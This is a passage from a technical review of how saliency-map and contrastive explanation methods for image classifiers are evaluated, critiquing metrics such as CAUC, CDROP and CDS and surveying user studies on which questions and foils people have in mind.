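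Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual-based Saliency Map*, found that the insertion and deletion tests disagreed widely on ResNet-50. They replaced 3.6 per cent of the pixels at each step with a blurred version. Of 15 entries, Integrated Gradients had the worst insertion score (37.38, against 56.43 for Grad-CAM) but the second-best deletion score (11.56, against 18.87 for Grad-CAM, which came last). The researchers suggest that methods like Integrated Gradients produce scattered maps, which locate important isolated pixels more accurately. They subtract the deletion score from the insertion score to get a single ranking, but this hides the disagreement.

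### Earlier contrastive metrics

Xie and colleagues designed two metrics for contrastive maps. Both follow the score

s = p_t × (1 − p_F),

where p_t is the target's probability and p_F is the total probability of the rival classes. If a map finds the evidence for the target over its rivals, deleting that evidence should lower p_t and raise p_F, so s should fall quickly.

The first metric, contrastive AUC or CAUC, is the area under this curve for the most salient pixels:

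CAUC = (1/n) × Σ s(r), summed from r = 1 to m.

Here n is the number of pixels in the image, m is the number whose saliency is at least half the maximum, and s(r) is the score after deleting the first r − 1 pixels. Smaller values are better. Xie and colleagues stop at m because their maps contain many pixels with zero saliency, which have no meaningful order.

Different maps have different values of m, and areas over different numbers of pixels are not comparable. Xie and colleagues therefore use the smallest m among the maps in a comparison, so each map's score depends on the other maps. Their two-stage method with Grad-CAM on ResNet-50 scores 5.78 × 10⁻³ in a comparison with other ways of contrasting classes, and 3.11 × 10⁻³ in a comparison of Grad-CAM with other attribution methods.

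The second metric, CDROP, avoids this by using all of each map's salient pixels:

CDROP = (s before deletion − s after deleting all m pixels) / log₂(1 + max(m, τ)/τ).

Larger CDROP values are better. The denominator penalises maps with more than τ salient pixels, where τ is 5 per cent of the image. For the cello in their main example, the ordinary Grad-CAM map has 12,402 salient pixels and a CDROP of 0.309, while the two-stage map has 2,377 and a CDROP of 0.505. If the image has the usual 224 × 224 pixels, the ordinary map's drop before the penalty was about 0.79, so the two-stage map scored higher only because of the penalty. Xie and colleagues justify the penalty by saying that too many salient pixels can distract a human user. This is reasonable, but the resulting score mixes how readable a map is with how well it reflects the model.

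Wang and colleagues propose a third metric, the class deviation score or CDS. It compares an image x with an altered version x_c:

CDS = (z_p(x) − z_p(x_c)) / (1 + D),

where z_p is the target's score and D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the other classes' outputs before and after the change, a measure of how far they have moved. Larger values are better, so a good alteration lowers the target and leaves every other class alone.

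Elisha and colleagues rightly object that CDS doesn't involve a foil. CDS even penalises some of the evidence relevant to a contrastive question. Removing the husky's mask raises the shih-tzu logit from 1 to 2, which makes the mask good evidence for husky over shih-tzu, but the rise increases D and lowers the score.

They also object to the threshold in CAUC. Some methods for transformers produce maps with few zeros, and the threshold may then cover only a small part of the salient region. CDROP uses the same threshold, so it has the same problem.

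Their third objection is to the multiplication in s. They write that it can give an informative map a "misleadingly low" CAUC when the foil starts with a low probability, but a low CAUC is a good result. A clearer objection is that when p_F is small, 1 − p_F is close to 1, so s is nearly equal to the target's probability and the metric reduces to an ordinary deletion test.

The dog example shows the effect. The next table gives the average of four scores after the first and second deletions. Smaller values are better in every row.

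| Score tracked | Snout, then mask (occlusion order) | Mask, then ears (contrastive order) |
|---|---|---|
| Husky probability | 0.37 | 0.58 |
| Husky probability × (1 − shih-tzu probability) | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Husky probability − shih-tzu probability | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Husky logit − shih-tzu logit | 2.00 | 0.50 |

The product still ranks the occlusion order above the contrastive order, even though the question is about the shih-tzu. Both differences rank the contrastive order higher. This supports Elisha and colleagues' decision to subtract probabilities in their metrics, although subtracting logits separates the two orders more clearly.

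### Four metrics for four questions

Elisha and colleagues black out the top 10 per cent of the pixels, then 20 per cent, and so on up to 90 per cent. Each of their metrics is the area under a curve over these nine masks. In the formulas, x_α is the image with the top fraction α of its pixels blacked out, and f_k is the softmax probability of class k. A is the predicted class and B is its foil. G and H are groups of g and h classes, respectively.

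| Metric | Question | Quantity under the curve |
|---|---|---|
| CCS (Contrastive Contrastivity Score) | Why sports car and not convertible? | f_A(x_α) − f_B(x_α) |
| CGC (Class Group Contrastivity) | Why sports car and not other cars? | ½ × [(1/g) Σ (f_k(x_α) − f_k(x)) + f_A(x) − f_A(x_α)], with k running over the other cars |
| PGS (Pointwise Group Score) | Why car? | (1/g) Σ (f_k(x) − f_k(x_α)), with k running over all cars |
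| CGS (Contrastive Group Score) | Why car and not truck? | ½ × [(1/g) Σ (f_k(x) − f_k(x_α)) + (1/h) Σ (f_j(x_α) − f_j(x))], with k over cars and j over trucks |

Higher values are meant to be better for all four metrics. Each metric uses a map that answers the matching question. For methods that had no contrastive or group version, Elisha and colleagues made one using their sums and differences of class scores.

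PGS separates evidence for a group from evidence for one member. For "why dog?", deleting the mask lowers the average probability of the two dog classes by only 0.02, because most of the probability the husky loses goes to the shih-tzu. Deleting the snout lowers the average by 0.22.

CGC is less successful because it averages the rivals' gains but counts the target's loss in full. Suppose a map of a sports car makes the model's probability for that class fall from 0.9 to zero. If all the lost probability goes to the convertible, one of nine rivals, CGC is ½ × (0.1 + 0.9) = 0.5. If it all goes to a class that isn't a car, CGC is 0.45. The scores are close, even though the first map has removed what separates a sports car from other cars and the second has removed what makes it a car. Adding up the rivals' gains instead of averaging them would give 0.9 and 0.45.

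A more basic problem is that CCS tests the reverse of the example question. Its formula uses a map that explains why the model predicts B over A, but in the experiments A is the model's top class and B is the runner-up from the same group. CCS therefore removes the evidence for the runner-up and measures the top class's lead. For an image that the model labels a sports car, this tests "why convertible and not sports car?"

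CCS is also the only one of the four that doesn't subtract the score of the intact image. In the dog example, the husky leads the shih-tzu by 0.86 before any deletion, and a map that highlights an empty patch of background leaves that lead unchanged. Following the correct map for "why shih-tzu rather than husky?", (0, −2, −1), deletes the snout and then the ears, and the lead averages 0.52. Deleting the ears before the snout gives an average of 0.66, although the ears are evidence for the husky. Deleting the snout lowers the lead because the cat becomes as likely as the husky, even though the difference between the two dogs' logits stays at 3.

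Subtracting the intact lead would not change the order of methods on a given image, because the intact lead is the same for every method. But it would show that the background patch had no effect and make images with different initial leads easier to compare.

One can also read CCS with the labels swapped, so that B is the predicted class. The formula then matches the example question, and the correct order gets the best score in the dog example. But the curve would start at −0.86, and a positive average would mean that the foil led the predicted class over most of the test.

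### The results and their units

Elisha and colleagues used the validation images of ImageNet, PASCAL VOC and COCO with two convolutional networks (ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-Base) and two vision transformers (ViT-Base and ViT-Small). They count ten methods, five for each type of network, but Iterated Integrated Attributions (IIA) is on both lists. IIA extends Integrated Gradients from the input to several layers inside the network.

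The ConvNeXt results on COCO are typical of the convolutional networks. Score-CAM, which is new in the table, uses each feature map as a mask and measures the effect on the class score.

| Metric | IIA | Grad-CAM | Score-CAM | SHAP | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 25.20 | 22.48 | 22.21 | 16.51 | 13.73 |
| CGC | 5.25 | 4.67 | 4.49 | 3.33 | 3.02 |
| PGS | 46.57 | 41.00 | 41.35 | 32.81 | 27.68 |
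| CGS | 36.38 | 32.33 | 31.96 | 26.6 | 23.21 |

The paper gives no unit for these numbers. If they are hundredths of a probability, the printed formula can't produce the PGS row. The probabilities in a group of g classes sum to at most 1, so their average can't fall by more than 1/g. Each group has at least five classes, so the largest possible fall is 0.2, or 20 in hundredths, and for the group of ten cars it is 10. All five methods in the table exceed 20 on both PGS and CGS, which has the same maximum.

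The CGC row looks too low on the same scale. A score of 4.67 for Grad-CAM would mean that the top class lost only about 0.1 of its probability on average, unless competing classes lost probability too. That is a small drop for masks that cover half the image on average. In the ordinary deletion test on the same images, the top class had an average probability of about 0.15 with Grad-CAM.

The PGS and CGS values may be high because the program adds up the probabilities in a group instead of averaging them, which would make the maximum 100. Or the program may add up the nine masks without dividing by nine. Anyone using the metrics should check the released code for their scale and for which class's evidence CCS removes.

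Elisha and colleagues conclude from the higher PGS and CGS scores that faithful explanations are easier to produce for groups than for single classes. Because CCS exceeds CGC, they also infer that contrasting with one alternative is easier than contrasting with a whole group. Neither conclusion follows, because the four metrics measure different quantities with different ranges. For example, CCS is a remaining lead, while PGS is a fall in probability. Even if the ranges matched, blacking out half of a photograph would lower the probability of "car" whichever map was used to choose the pixels. A random ranking of the pixels would show how much of each score comes from the masking alone, but the tables don't include one.

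IIA has the highest score on all four metrics for every network and dataset. Three of the four people who wrote the taxonomy paper, Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein, also helped invent IIA. This is a reason to want an independent replication, though it doesn't make the result wrong. The need is greater because the paper attributes IIA's success to its use of several layers without testing versions that use fewer.

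IIA ranks third on CDROP, behind Score-CAM and Grad-CAM, on both convolutional networks and all three datasets. Elisha and colleagues call this surprising and suggest that CDROP penalises sparse maps. Its explicit penalty applies instead to maps with many salient pixels, though a sparse map can still score badly because the test deletes less of the image. IIA's high scores on the other metrics are not by themselves evidence against CDROP, since the disagreement could equally be a reason to doubt those metrics.

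### Whether the question changes the ranking

The results show almost no sign that different methods do best on different questions, even though one might expect this if the reference frame and granularity matter for choosing a method. Four networks, three datasets and four metrics give 48 rankings. The order for the convolutional networks always matches the table above, except that Score-CAM overtakes Grad-CAM on PGS for ConvNeXt on COCO. The order for the transformers never changes.

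Ordinary deletion ranks the methods slightly differently, putting Score-CAM ahead of Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients ahead of SHAP. Neither axis easily explains the difference. PGS is pointwise, like deletion, and CCS also concerns single classes, but both usually agree with the other new metrics.

This doesn't refute the taxonomy, because the experiment scores each method only on maps that answer the right question. It compares algorithms, and an algorithm that is good at finding influential pixels may be good at it for any function. Testing the axes would also require scoring maps that answer the wrong question, such as the pointwise Grad-CAM map on CCS.

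Xie and colleagues ran a test closer to this one on 10,000 ImageNet images, using their own metrics. They compared a separate map for each class with their two-stage contrast, using two attribution methods. The table gives CDROP in hundredths, and higher is better.

| Network and maps | Grad-CAM | RISE |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, separate maps | 6.84 | 8.19 |
| ResNet-50, two-stage contrast | 8.21 | 8.97 |
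| GoogleNet, separate maps | 6.56 | 7.68 |
| GoogleNet, two-stage contrast | 7.64 | 8.32 |

Switching Grad-CAM to contrastive maps improves its score about as much as replacing it with RISE does. RISE stays ahead of Grad-CAM either way, so the choice of question affects the quality of the map but not which algorithm is better. The comparison is imperfect because the two-stage maps are often more concentrated, which directly improves their CDROP scores. However, CAUC doesn't penalize less concentrated maps, and the two-stage contrast also scores better on it in all four cases.

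The axes may therefore be more useful for choosing what to explain than for choosing how to compute the explanation. A user with a contrastive question benefits from changing the function that Grad-CAM explains, but so far has little reason to think that the best algorithm differs between cells of the grid.

### When the test shares a choice with the method

Covert, Lundberg and Lee describe removal-based explanations by how the method removes features, which model output it tracks and how it summarises the effects. A deletion test also involves these three choices, and it gives an advantage to methods that use the same options. For example, the test might remove pixels by painting them black, track a class probability and summarise the result as an area.

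In the simplest case, the advantage is guaranteed. Occlusion ranks each feature by how far the output falls when it is removed. If a deletion test removes features in the same way and tracks the same output, no other method can choose a better first feature. The marginal ranking had a similar guarantee in the loan experiment by Chen and colleagues.

Different baselines can reverse a ranking even when both maps are right. For the husky logit in the dog example, Integrated Gradients gives the map (2, 1, 1) with the blank baseline (0, 0, 0) and the map (0, 1, 1) with the plain dog (1, 0, 0) as the baseline. When features tie, we delete the mask before the ears.

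| Deleted features take their values from | Map with blank baseline | Map with plain-dog baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Blank input | 4, 2, 1, 0 | 4, 3, 2, 0 |
| Plain dog | 4, 4, 3, 2 | 4, 3, 2, 2 |

Each cell lists the husky logit before and after each deletion. The logit falls faster with the first map when the test deletes to the blank input, and faster with the second when it deletes to the plain dog. The second map does better in that test because the first map's first deletion is the snout, which both animals have. Neither result shows that one baseline is better.

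When an attribution method and a deletion test use the same baseline, the test can also miss what the method overlooks. If a method with a black baseline gives no credit to black pixels, a deletion test with black masks won't detect the omission, because painting those pixels black changes nothing.

The class deviation score (CDS) is a clear example of a metric that shares its goal with a method. To answer "why P?", Wang and colleagues' own method searches for a small change to the image that lowers the target's logit while keeping the other logits where they were. CDS rewards a lower target score and penalises changes to the other classes. With ResNet-50 on ImageNet images, their method scored 5.96, and the next best scored 4.43. They attribute the advantage to their method's explicit control over the non-target classes. The result confirms that the search works, but it is little evidence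 that the method's maps are better answers.

Attribution methods that rely on removal can still perform differently on the same metrics. RISE and LIME both mask parts of the image and run the model again, but when Xie and colleagues compared four attribution methods on CAUC and CDROP, RISE came first and LIME last. On ResNet-50, RISE had a CDROP score of 8.97 and LIME had 4.89. The size and shape of the masks may matter as much as whether a method uses them.

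Elisha and colleagues respond to the concern about black masks by saying they also tried Gaussian blur, uniform noise, the other baselines Sturmfels and colleagues had suggested, and inpainting that preserves texture. They report similar results on all four metrics but don't give figures for these variants. If these results hold, the rankings don't depend on black pixels in particular. The tests would still share other choices with the methods, such as which output to track.

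The missing figures matter more because other published results rank Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients in opposite order. In Elisha and colleagues' deletion test with black pixels, where lower scores are better, Grad-CAM scores 14.73 and Integrated Gradients 18.45 for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. In Wang and colleagues' test with blur, on the same type of network and ImageNet-style images, Integrated Gradients does much better, with 11.56 against 18.87 for Grad-CAM. The two studies also differ in their images, step sizes and perhaps the methods' settings, so the masking may not be the cause. A table that changed only the masking would settle this.

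The range of the masks matters too. When 90 per cent of the image is deleted, the areas deleted under any two maps overlap on at least 80 per cent of the image. The last few steps therefore mostly measure how the network responds to an almost black picture, yet they count as much as the first few.

### Tests with a known answer

One way to avoid these problems is to build a case in which the right answer is known beforehand. An early step in this direction was GridPG, which arranges n × n images in a grid, with each class occurring at most once. It then measures what share of the positive attribution for a class lies in that class's cell:

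L = positive attribution in the cell / positive attribution in the whole grid.

A perfect score is 1, and a uniform map scores 1/n².

But the model sees the whole grid, so other cells may influence the output. If a husky and a shih-tzu share a grid, the shih-tzu's snout also supports the husky logit. A faithful pointwise map should highlight both snouts, which would lower its GridPG score. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) raises the general problem that attribution outside the cell may be faithful.

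Rao and colleagues address this in that paper with DiFull, which changes the model so that each class's output is connected only to its own cell. Attributing any of the husky's score to another cell is then certainly wrong, because nothing in that cell can affect the score.

A small example shows how Grad-CAM can fail this test. Suppose a filter's activation is 1 in the husky's cell and 3 in a disconnected cell, and the husky logit is twice the activation in its own cell. The gradients are 2 and 0, and Grad-CAM averages them to get a weight of 1. Multiplying the activations by this weight gives scores of 1 and 3, so three quarters of the attribution goes to a cell that can't affect the logit. Occlusion gives scores of 2 and 0. None of the design axes would have shown this fault, because it comes from averaging the gradients over the whole grid.

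DiFull can only show that a map credits irrelevant parts of the input. A method that put the whole score on one arbitrary pixel in the correct cell would pass. Because every output has its own region of the input, the test also can't show whether a contrastive map separates two classes that compete for the same evidence, such as the husky and the shih-tzu in a single photograph.

FunnyBirds, a set of artificial birds that Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth introduced in 2023, gives more detailed results. The program that draws the birds can omit a beak or a wing and draw the rest as before, without leaving a black patch. Researchers can run the model on birds with and without a part to measure how much the part matters, then compare this with the explanation.

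This "known answer" is still an occlusion score, with body parts as the feature unit and a bird without the part as the baseline. In the dog example, occlusion assigns 0.42 of the husky probability to the snout and 0.24 to the mask, while their Shapley values are both 0.30. Treating the occlusion scores as the truth would count the Shapley values as errors, although the two methods summarise the same model differently. The advantage of artificial birds is that we know how removing a part changed the image, but we still have to choose a summary rule.

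The backdoor benchmark that compared explanations of logits and probabilities uses models that have learned to predict a certain class whenever a planted trigger appears, so a good map should point to the trigger. This gives a known answer to a pointwise question, provided that the model relies on all of the trigger. One could extend the idea to contrastive questions by planting one feature that supports two classes and another that separates them. A contrastive map should then mark only the feature that separates them.

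### Recent tests that change one setting at a time

Williamson and colleagues' 2025 overlap test changes only the question, applying the same method to the same image for a second class. It doesn't remove any pixels, so it has no baseline that the methods could also use.

*Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) applies different tests to the same attribution question. It compares an ordinary classifier of brain tumours with one whose training also regularised its explanations. The second classifier's maps matched the tumours better. Its insertion score was also better, 0.78 against 0.73, but its deletion score was worse, 0.41 against 0.36, and a third removal test gave 0.57 for both. The insertion and deletion differences are smaller than the reported spreads of 0.06 to 0.07. A paper could have claimed that the training made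 the explanations more faithful or less faithful, depending on whether it reported only insertion or only deletion.

Changing the unit of explanation can also change a ranking. *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (2026) studies the citations that language models attach to their answers, a different kind of attribution from saliency scores. It finds that the size of the passage a citation covers changes which model looks better, while the correctness of the answers stays about the same. A benchmark that uses one passage size can therefore misrank the models for someone who needs a different size. Nobody seems to have run the equivalent test for the four metrics of Elisha and colleagues, for example by scoring the same maps as pixels and as regions.

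Removal tests are now also used to evaluate explanations of language models' reasoning. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) reports that adding causal influence to five attribution methods improved them in all 40 comparisons on two small models, by 11 per cent on average. The comparisons used two datasets and two metrics, both based on perturbing the input. These results are good evidence that the improvement doesn't depend on one method or model, but weaker evidence that it would hold if text were removed in a different way, or if the question were why the model gave one answer rather than another.

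## Whether the axes match the questions people ask

The tests in the previous section compare maps with models and involve no people. Yet the usual reason for classifying explanations by reference frame and class granularity is that people ask different questions. The argument has three premises:

1. People who want an explanation often have an alternative in mind, and they ask at different levels of detail, about a husky or about a dog.
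2. A map that answers some other question misleads them.
3. A map that answers their own question helps them.

Elisha and colleagues rely on this argument. They call their taxonomy "human aligned" in their paper's title and claim that users rarely ask only why the model chose a class. But they evaluate it with automatic metrics and report no user study. They say such studies are costly and often specific to one task.

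Even if the argument failed, the axes would still distinguish methods, because a difference of logits and a single logit are different functions regardless of what people ask. The argument matters for deciding whether designers should offer users the choice.

### What people ask

In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) interviewed 20 designers of AI products at IBM about what their users wanted to know. They prepared a "question bank" with nine categories: the system's input, output and performance, how it works overall, why it made a prediction, why it didn't make another, what would happen if something changed, how to get a different result, and how to keep the current one. The designers mentioned 170 user questions, of which 124 fitted the bank. Most of the nine categories are unrelated to saliency maps.

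Questions about single predictions came up for every product and often ranked at the top. Users asked them mainly after a surprising result. Several designers complained that the available tools could answer "why" but not "why not". One designer, who worked with text, found that highlighting the words behind a wrong prediction did not explain the error.

These interviews show a demand for contrast but not how common it is. To save time, Liao and colleagues put "why" and "why not" on the same card, so the card's high rank could reflect either question. They also learned about users only from designers, who all worked at one company. *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users* (2023) found only a few studies that had used the question bank to study users' needs empirically, including a survey of 20 users of a bird-identification app.

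Some contrastive questions ask about another input instead of another class, so they call for a baseline, not a foil. One designer was dissatisfied with LIME's explanation that a pair of jeans would not sell because it was boot cut, and wanted to know whether a skinny cut would be different. LIME draws its replacements at random, so its score averages over several cuts, although the designer asked about only one.

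None of the nine categories separates questions about a class from questions about a group, so the best evidence on the level of detail people ask about comes from research on how they name things. Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues showed in 1976 that people usually name objects at a middle, "basic" level. Shown a picture of a kitchen chair, they usually say "chair" and seldom "furniture" or "kitchen chair". Most people would likewise call a husky a dog, but ImageNet classifiers have no "dog" class.

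The preferred level also depends on the person and the object. Tanaka and Taylor found in 1991 that dog and bird experts often used more specific names in their own field. People also tend to use specific names for unusual members of a category, such as penguins. This supports a granularity axis with no single default, although people don't necessarily want explanations at the level at which they name things. Elisha and colleagues suggest that clinicians might prefer explanations at the level of organs and patients at the level of lesions. One would guess the opposite from the research on experts, and a user study could show which is right.

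### Reading a map without its question

*See What I Mean?* (2025) proposes a cognitive model of how people understand explanations and applies it to a heat map for a photograph labelled "tench", a fish. The viewer notices the brightest red region first and interprets it using what they know about heat maps, then adds what they know about the classifier, its data and the explanation method. Unless a caption states which question the heat map answers, the viewer has to assume one.

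In the dog example, a correct map could mislead a reader who assumes it answers a different question. The map for "why husky rather than shih-tzu?" is (0, 2, 1). Someone who reads it as an answer to "why husky?" will expect the husky logit to stay the same without the snout, but it falls from 4 to 2.

Experiments that measure this kind of mistake directly are hard to find. In Xie and colleagues' study, students given separate class maps did no better than guessing, which shows that pointwise maps can fail to answer a contrastive question. But the students may have known they were guessing, so the study doesn't show that they formed false beliefs.

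HIVE, a 2022 set of user studies by Kim, Meister and colleagues, comes closer. It had nearly 1,000 participants and covered four kinds of visual explanation, including Grad-CAM. In one task, people saw explanations for several candidate classes and had to pick the correct prediction. The explanations increased people's trust even in wrong predictions, but were not distinct enough for people to tell correct predictions from incorrect ones. This misplaced trust is harmful, but any persuasive-looking picture could cause it. HIVE did not compare these maps with contrastive ones, so we can't attribute the misplaced trust to the mismatch between map and question.

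Experts may notice the problem and find the maps unhelpful. *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025) asked seven radiologists about five saliency maps from a system that diagnoses a muscle disease. None of the radiologists agreed that the maps were specific, but they were largely neutral about the amount of detail and their overall satisfaction. A doctor who finds a map too general to act on is probably not misled by it.

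The design of *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) could be adapted to test the premise properly. The study recruited 200 people from 21 countries and showed them saliency maps for photographs that each contained at least two objects. Participants had to identify each map's target without knowing which text prompt had produced it, and learned the answer afterwards. An adapted study could use maps for two questions about a single object, such as "why husky?" and "why husky rather than shih-tzu?", and ask participants which question produced each map. It could also show the same map with a correct caption, a wrong caption or no caption, and ask people what would happen if part of the picture were missing.

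### Whether a matched explanation helps

The most informative experiment on matching the foil to the person uses text instead of saliency maps. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) asked US adults to choose the best of seven exercises for fictional people. One of them, Natalie, is 62, wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and likes indoor group activities. The AI suggests pilates, while many people would choose resistance training. The contrastive explanation focuses on flexibility, where pilates is better than resistance training, while the ordinary, "unilateral" explanation lists everything in favour of pilates.

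The program finds the relevant differences by subtraction, as a contrastive saliency map does. For each need, it multiplies the need's weight by how well an exercise meets that need, then subtracts the foil's product from the recommended exercise's. GPT-4 turns the result into prose.

Buçinca and colleagues recruited 800 people and analysed the results of 628 after excluding those who seemed inattentive or confused. Each participant solved five problems alone, 14 with one kind of help, and five more alone. The table gives the share of correct answers on the last five problems, adjusted for the first five. Cohen's d is the difference, in standard deviations, from the group without AI.

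| Help on the middle 14 problems | Final score | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.32 | – |
| Unilateral explanation | 0.39 | 0.30 (not significant) |
| Contrast with a random exercise | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Contrast with the participant's own answer, shown afterwards | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Contrast with a predicted human answer | 0.47 | 0.65 |

People learned more from explanations that contrasted an answer with a predicted one than from unilateral explanations (d = 0.35, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.11 to 0.60). However, the two kinds of explanation differed in more than the question they answered, because the contrastive ones also showed participants a second option and told them what many people would choose.

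The random foil is a better control because its presentation is identical to the predicted foil's, so the comparison isolates the choice of foil. The predicted foil did better by 0.06 (d = 0.26), but the evidence is weak because the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.09). Buçinca and colleagues point out that even a random exercise was a fairly reasonable alternative, which would make the advantage of a good foil look smaller than it might be elsewhere.

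Using the participant's own answer as the foil did not significantly improve on the unilateral condition, and participants felt less competent and less free to choose than those who saw a predicted foil. The timing may have been the reason, since the explanation came as criticism of a decision they had already made. When a participant agreed with the AI, there was also nothing to contrast, so they received a unilateral explanation instead.

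None of the contrastive explanations made people more careful about bad advice. When the AI was wrong, people followed it 58 per cent of the time, whether the explanation was unilateral or contrasted the AI's answer with a predicted foil. The predicted foil was also wrong in those cases, so comparing the two options could not lead anyone to the right answer.

These results may not fully apply to saliency maps. Immediately after the lesson, the experiment measured how much people had learned about choosing exercises, but not whether they understood the AI. Someone can learn that pilates improves flexibility without knowing how the AI weighs flexibility against muscle.

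*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) studies software agents that choose actions using beliefs, desires and intentions. An agent gives six reasons when asked why it fetched its own staff card on the way to get coffee. If the question is contrastive, asking why it fetched its own card instead of a colleague's, the agent gives only the two reasons that its own card was available and that it preferred to use that one. Winikoff found some evidence that people in a study preferred contrastive answers, and that these answers led to more trust and a stronger feeling of understanding. But explanations in general brought no clear benefit, and in some situations a full explanation was worse than none. A feeling of understanding is also weaker evidence that someone understands the agent than a correct prediction about it.

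In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2022), Colin, Fel and colleagues tested with 1,150 participants whether saliency maps help people predict a classifier's decisions. People studied the classifier's decisions together with the maps, then predicted its decisions on new images. The maps helped when a husky-or-wolf classifier relied on the background, but not when the task was to tell two kinds of fox apart on ImageNet.

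This result casts some doubt on the claim that matching the question is enough. A map shows where the evidence is, which is sufficient to reveal that a classifier is relying on snow. But if the evidence for both foxes is in the face, even a perfect contrastive map might highlight only the face, without showing whether its colour or its shape made the difference.

A systematic review, *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), found a similar pattern across user studies of saliency maps. The maps rarely helped in ordinary image classification. In other tasks, the convincing successes came when people had to know where to look, particularly when the important features were easy to see but hard to find unaided. The review recommends that future studies choose tasks that suit the information a saliency map can provide. Matching a method to a person's question therefore matters, but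 the match must cover the kind of answer they need as well as the class and the foil.

Newer studies don't always test the question the axes are about. *MorphoSHAP* (2026) showed 43 people heat maps beside masked images and asked them to name the object. Each person saw five examples from each of four methods, in random order. The task measures whether a map preserves enough of an object for people to recognise it, but not whether the map separates two similar classes.

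### The foil that nobody states

Even if matched explanations help, a program has to identify the question before it can match an explanation to it, and people often leave out the foil. When someone asked Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, he supposedly replied, "Because that's where the money is." His answer explains why he chose banks over other places, but the questioner wanted to know why he robbed anything.

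*Why Someone Asked 'Why'* (Besch and Gerstenberg, 2026) uses this example to introduce an experiment on how people guess the foil. Two hundred people, split into four groups, read 15 short stories. In one, Frank wants cooler air, and turning on the air conditioning would work better than opening a window. Then Sally opens the window, and someone asks why. One group chose which of three alternatives the questioner had in mind. The other groups judged what could happen next, which alternative was closest to what happened, or what could have happened instead.

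Foil choices correlated at 0.58 with expectations beforehand, 0.62 with closeness, and 0.82 with judgements of what could have happened instead. For the window, the likeliest foil is that Sally could have turned on the air conditioning. It was already one of the plausible events beforehand, but learning that it was Sally who acted makes it the likeliest alternative. (The study doesn't show that all why-questions are contrastive, because every answer on offer was a contrast.)

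Many programs use the runner-up class as the foil, which roughly amounts to choosing the foil by closeness. In their experiments, Elisha and colleagues use the second-highest class from the same semantic group. This will often be a good guess, since closeness and hindsight judgements correlated at 0.73 in Besch and Gerstenberg's data. When the guess is wrong, the explanation can be wrong in direction as well as emphasis.

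Suppose a visitor thinks the animal in the dog example is a cat and asks "why husky?". The right map is (3, 1, −1), but a program that compares husky only with other dogs returns the shih-tzu contrast, (0, 2, 1). The visitor will conclude that the snout was irrelevant, although it was the main evidence against a cat. They will also think the pointed ears favored husky over cat, when the ears favored cat.

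The same rule misses rivals from other groups, such as the syringe that a classifier confused with a screwdriver, and its foils tend to be too specific. The runner-up to a husky may be another sled dog whose name most visitors don't know, so they are unlikely to have had it in mind. And when a model makes a mistake, the natural foil is the correct class, which the model may have ranked much lower.

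Buçinca and colleagues criticise using the closest class as the foil, which they call "model-centric". They instead use a prediction from a second model trained on the choices of people working without AI. For an image classifier, this would require records of how people mislabel similar pictures. Modelling one average person also represents individuals poorly when they disagree, and Buçinca and colleagues found that their participants' choices varied a great deal.

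A language model might infer the foil from a conversation. Besch and Gerstenberg gave their task to four models and compared each model's most common answer with people's. Llama-3.1-70B matched in 12 of the 15 stories, GPT-5.2 in 10, Mistral-7B in 6 and Qwen2.5-7B in 5. Guessing would match in about 5. Newer models may do better, but these results don't justify letting a model choose the foil without showing the user its choice.

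If a user names no foil, Winikoff's program avoids guessing by finding every valid one and including any reason that matters for at least one of them. This is safe, but it can remove the advantage of a contrast. In the dog example, each of the three features matters for either the shih-tzu or the cat, so the answer includes them all. With 1,000 classes, the answer would probably include most of the picture.

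A simpler solution for saliency maps is to start with a plausible foil, print it above the map ("compared with shih-tzu"), and let the user pick another. If the method is linear in the output, the program can store one logit map per class and subtract a different one when the user changes the foil. Choosing from a menu is also easier than committing to an answer before seeing the AI's, which seems to be what people in the exercise experiment disliked.

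### Starting from the stakeholder

Other schemes start with the person who needs the explanation and turn to the method afterwards. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* covers who needs an explanation, what needs explaining and how to deliver it. It distinguishes developers, who debug a model; operators, such as doctors, who act on its outputs; validators, such as auditors; and subjects, such as patients, whom the decisions affect. It then compares methods by scope, by whether they explain behaviour or internal mechanisms, by how much access to the model they need, and by cost. The explanation may be numerical, visual, textual or interactive.

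The scheme's main illustration is a thought experiment in which a hospital model estimates the risk that a patient with heart failure will return within 30 days, and a clinician wants an explanation that supports an intervention. The scheme leads to SHAP values, shown as a ranked bar chart. This is slightly odd, because the paper's table recommends SHAP for developers and validators, and counterfactuals for operators. According to the paper, though, the table is only a starting point, and a suitable presentation should make SHAP usable for a clinician.

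Even for the same stakeholder and the same type of bar chart, SHAP scores depend on the reference group. Suppose a linear model adds 2 points to the risk score for each earlier hospital stay, and the patient has had three. If the reference group is heart-failure patients, who average three stays, the marginal SHAP value for earlier stays is 2 × (3 − 3) = 0. If it is all the hospital's patients, who average one stay, the value is 2 × (3 − 1) = 4.

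A single clinician may also ask several questions about the same patient. If the system sorts patients into risk categories as well as scoring them, they might include these:

| Clinician's question | Output to explain | Comparison input |
|---|---|---|
| Why is this patient's risk high? | Risk score | Average heart-failure patient |
| Why has it risen since last month? | Risk score | The same patient's data from last month |
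| Why "high" and not "medium"? | Difference between the two categories' scores | Average heart-failure patient |

The method-level axes specify a calculation for each question, which a job title can't do. But the clinician wanted to intervene, and none of these calculations shows which treatment would prevent another stay, because that requires knowing what causes readmission.

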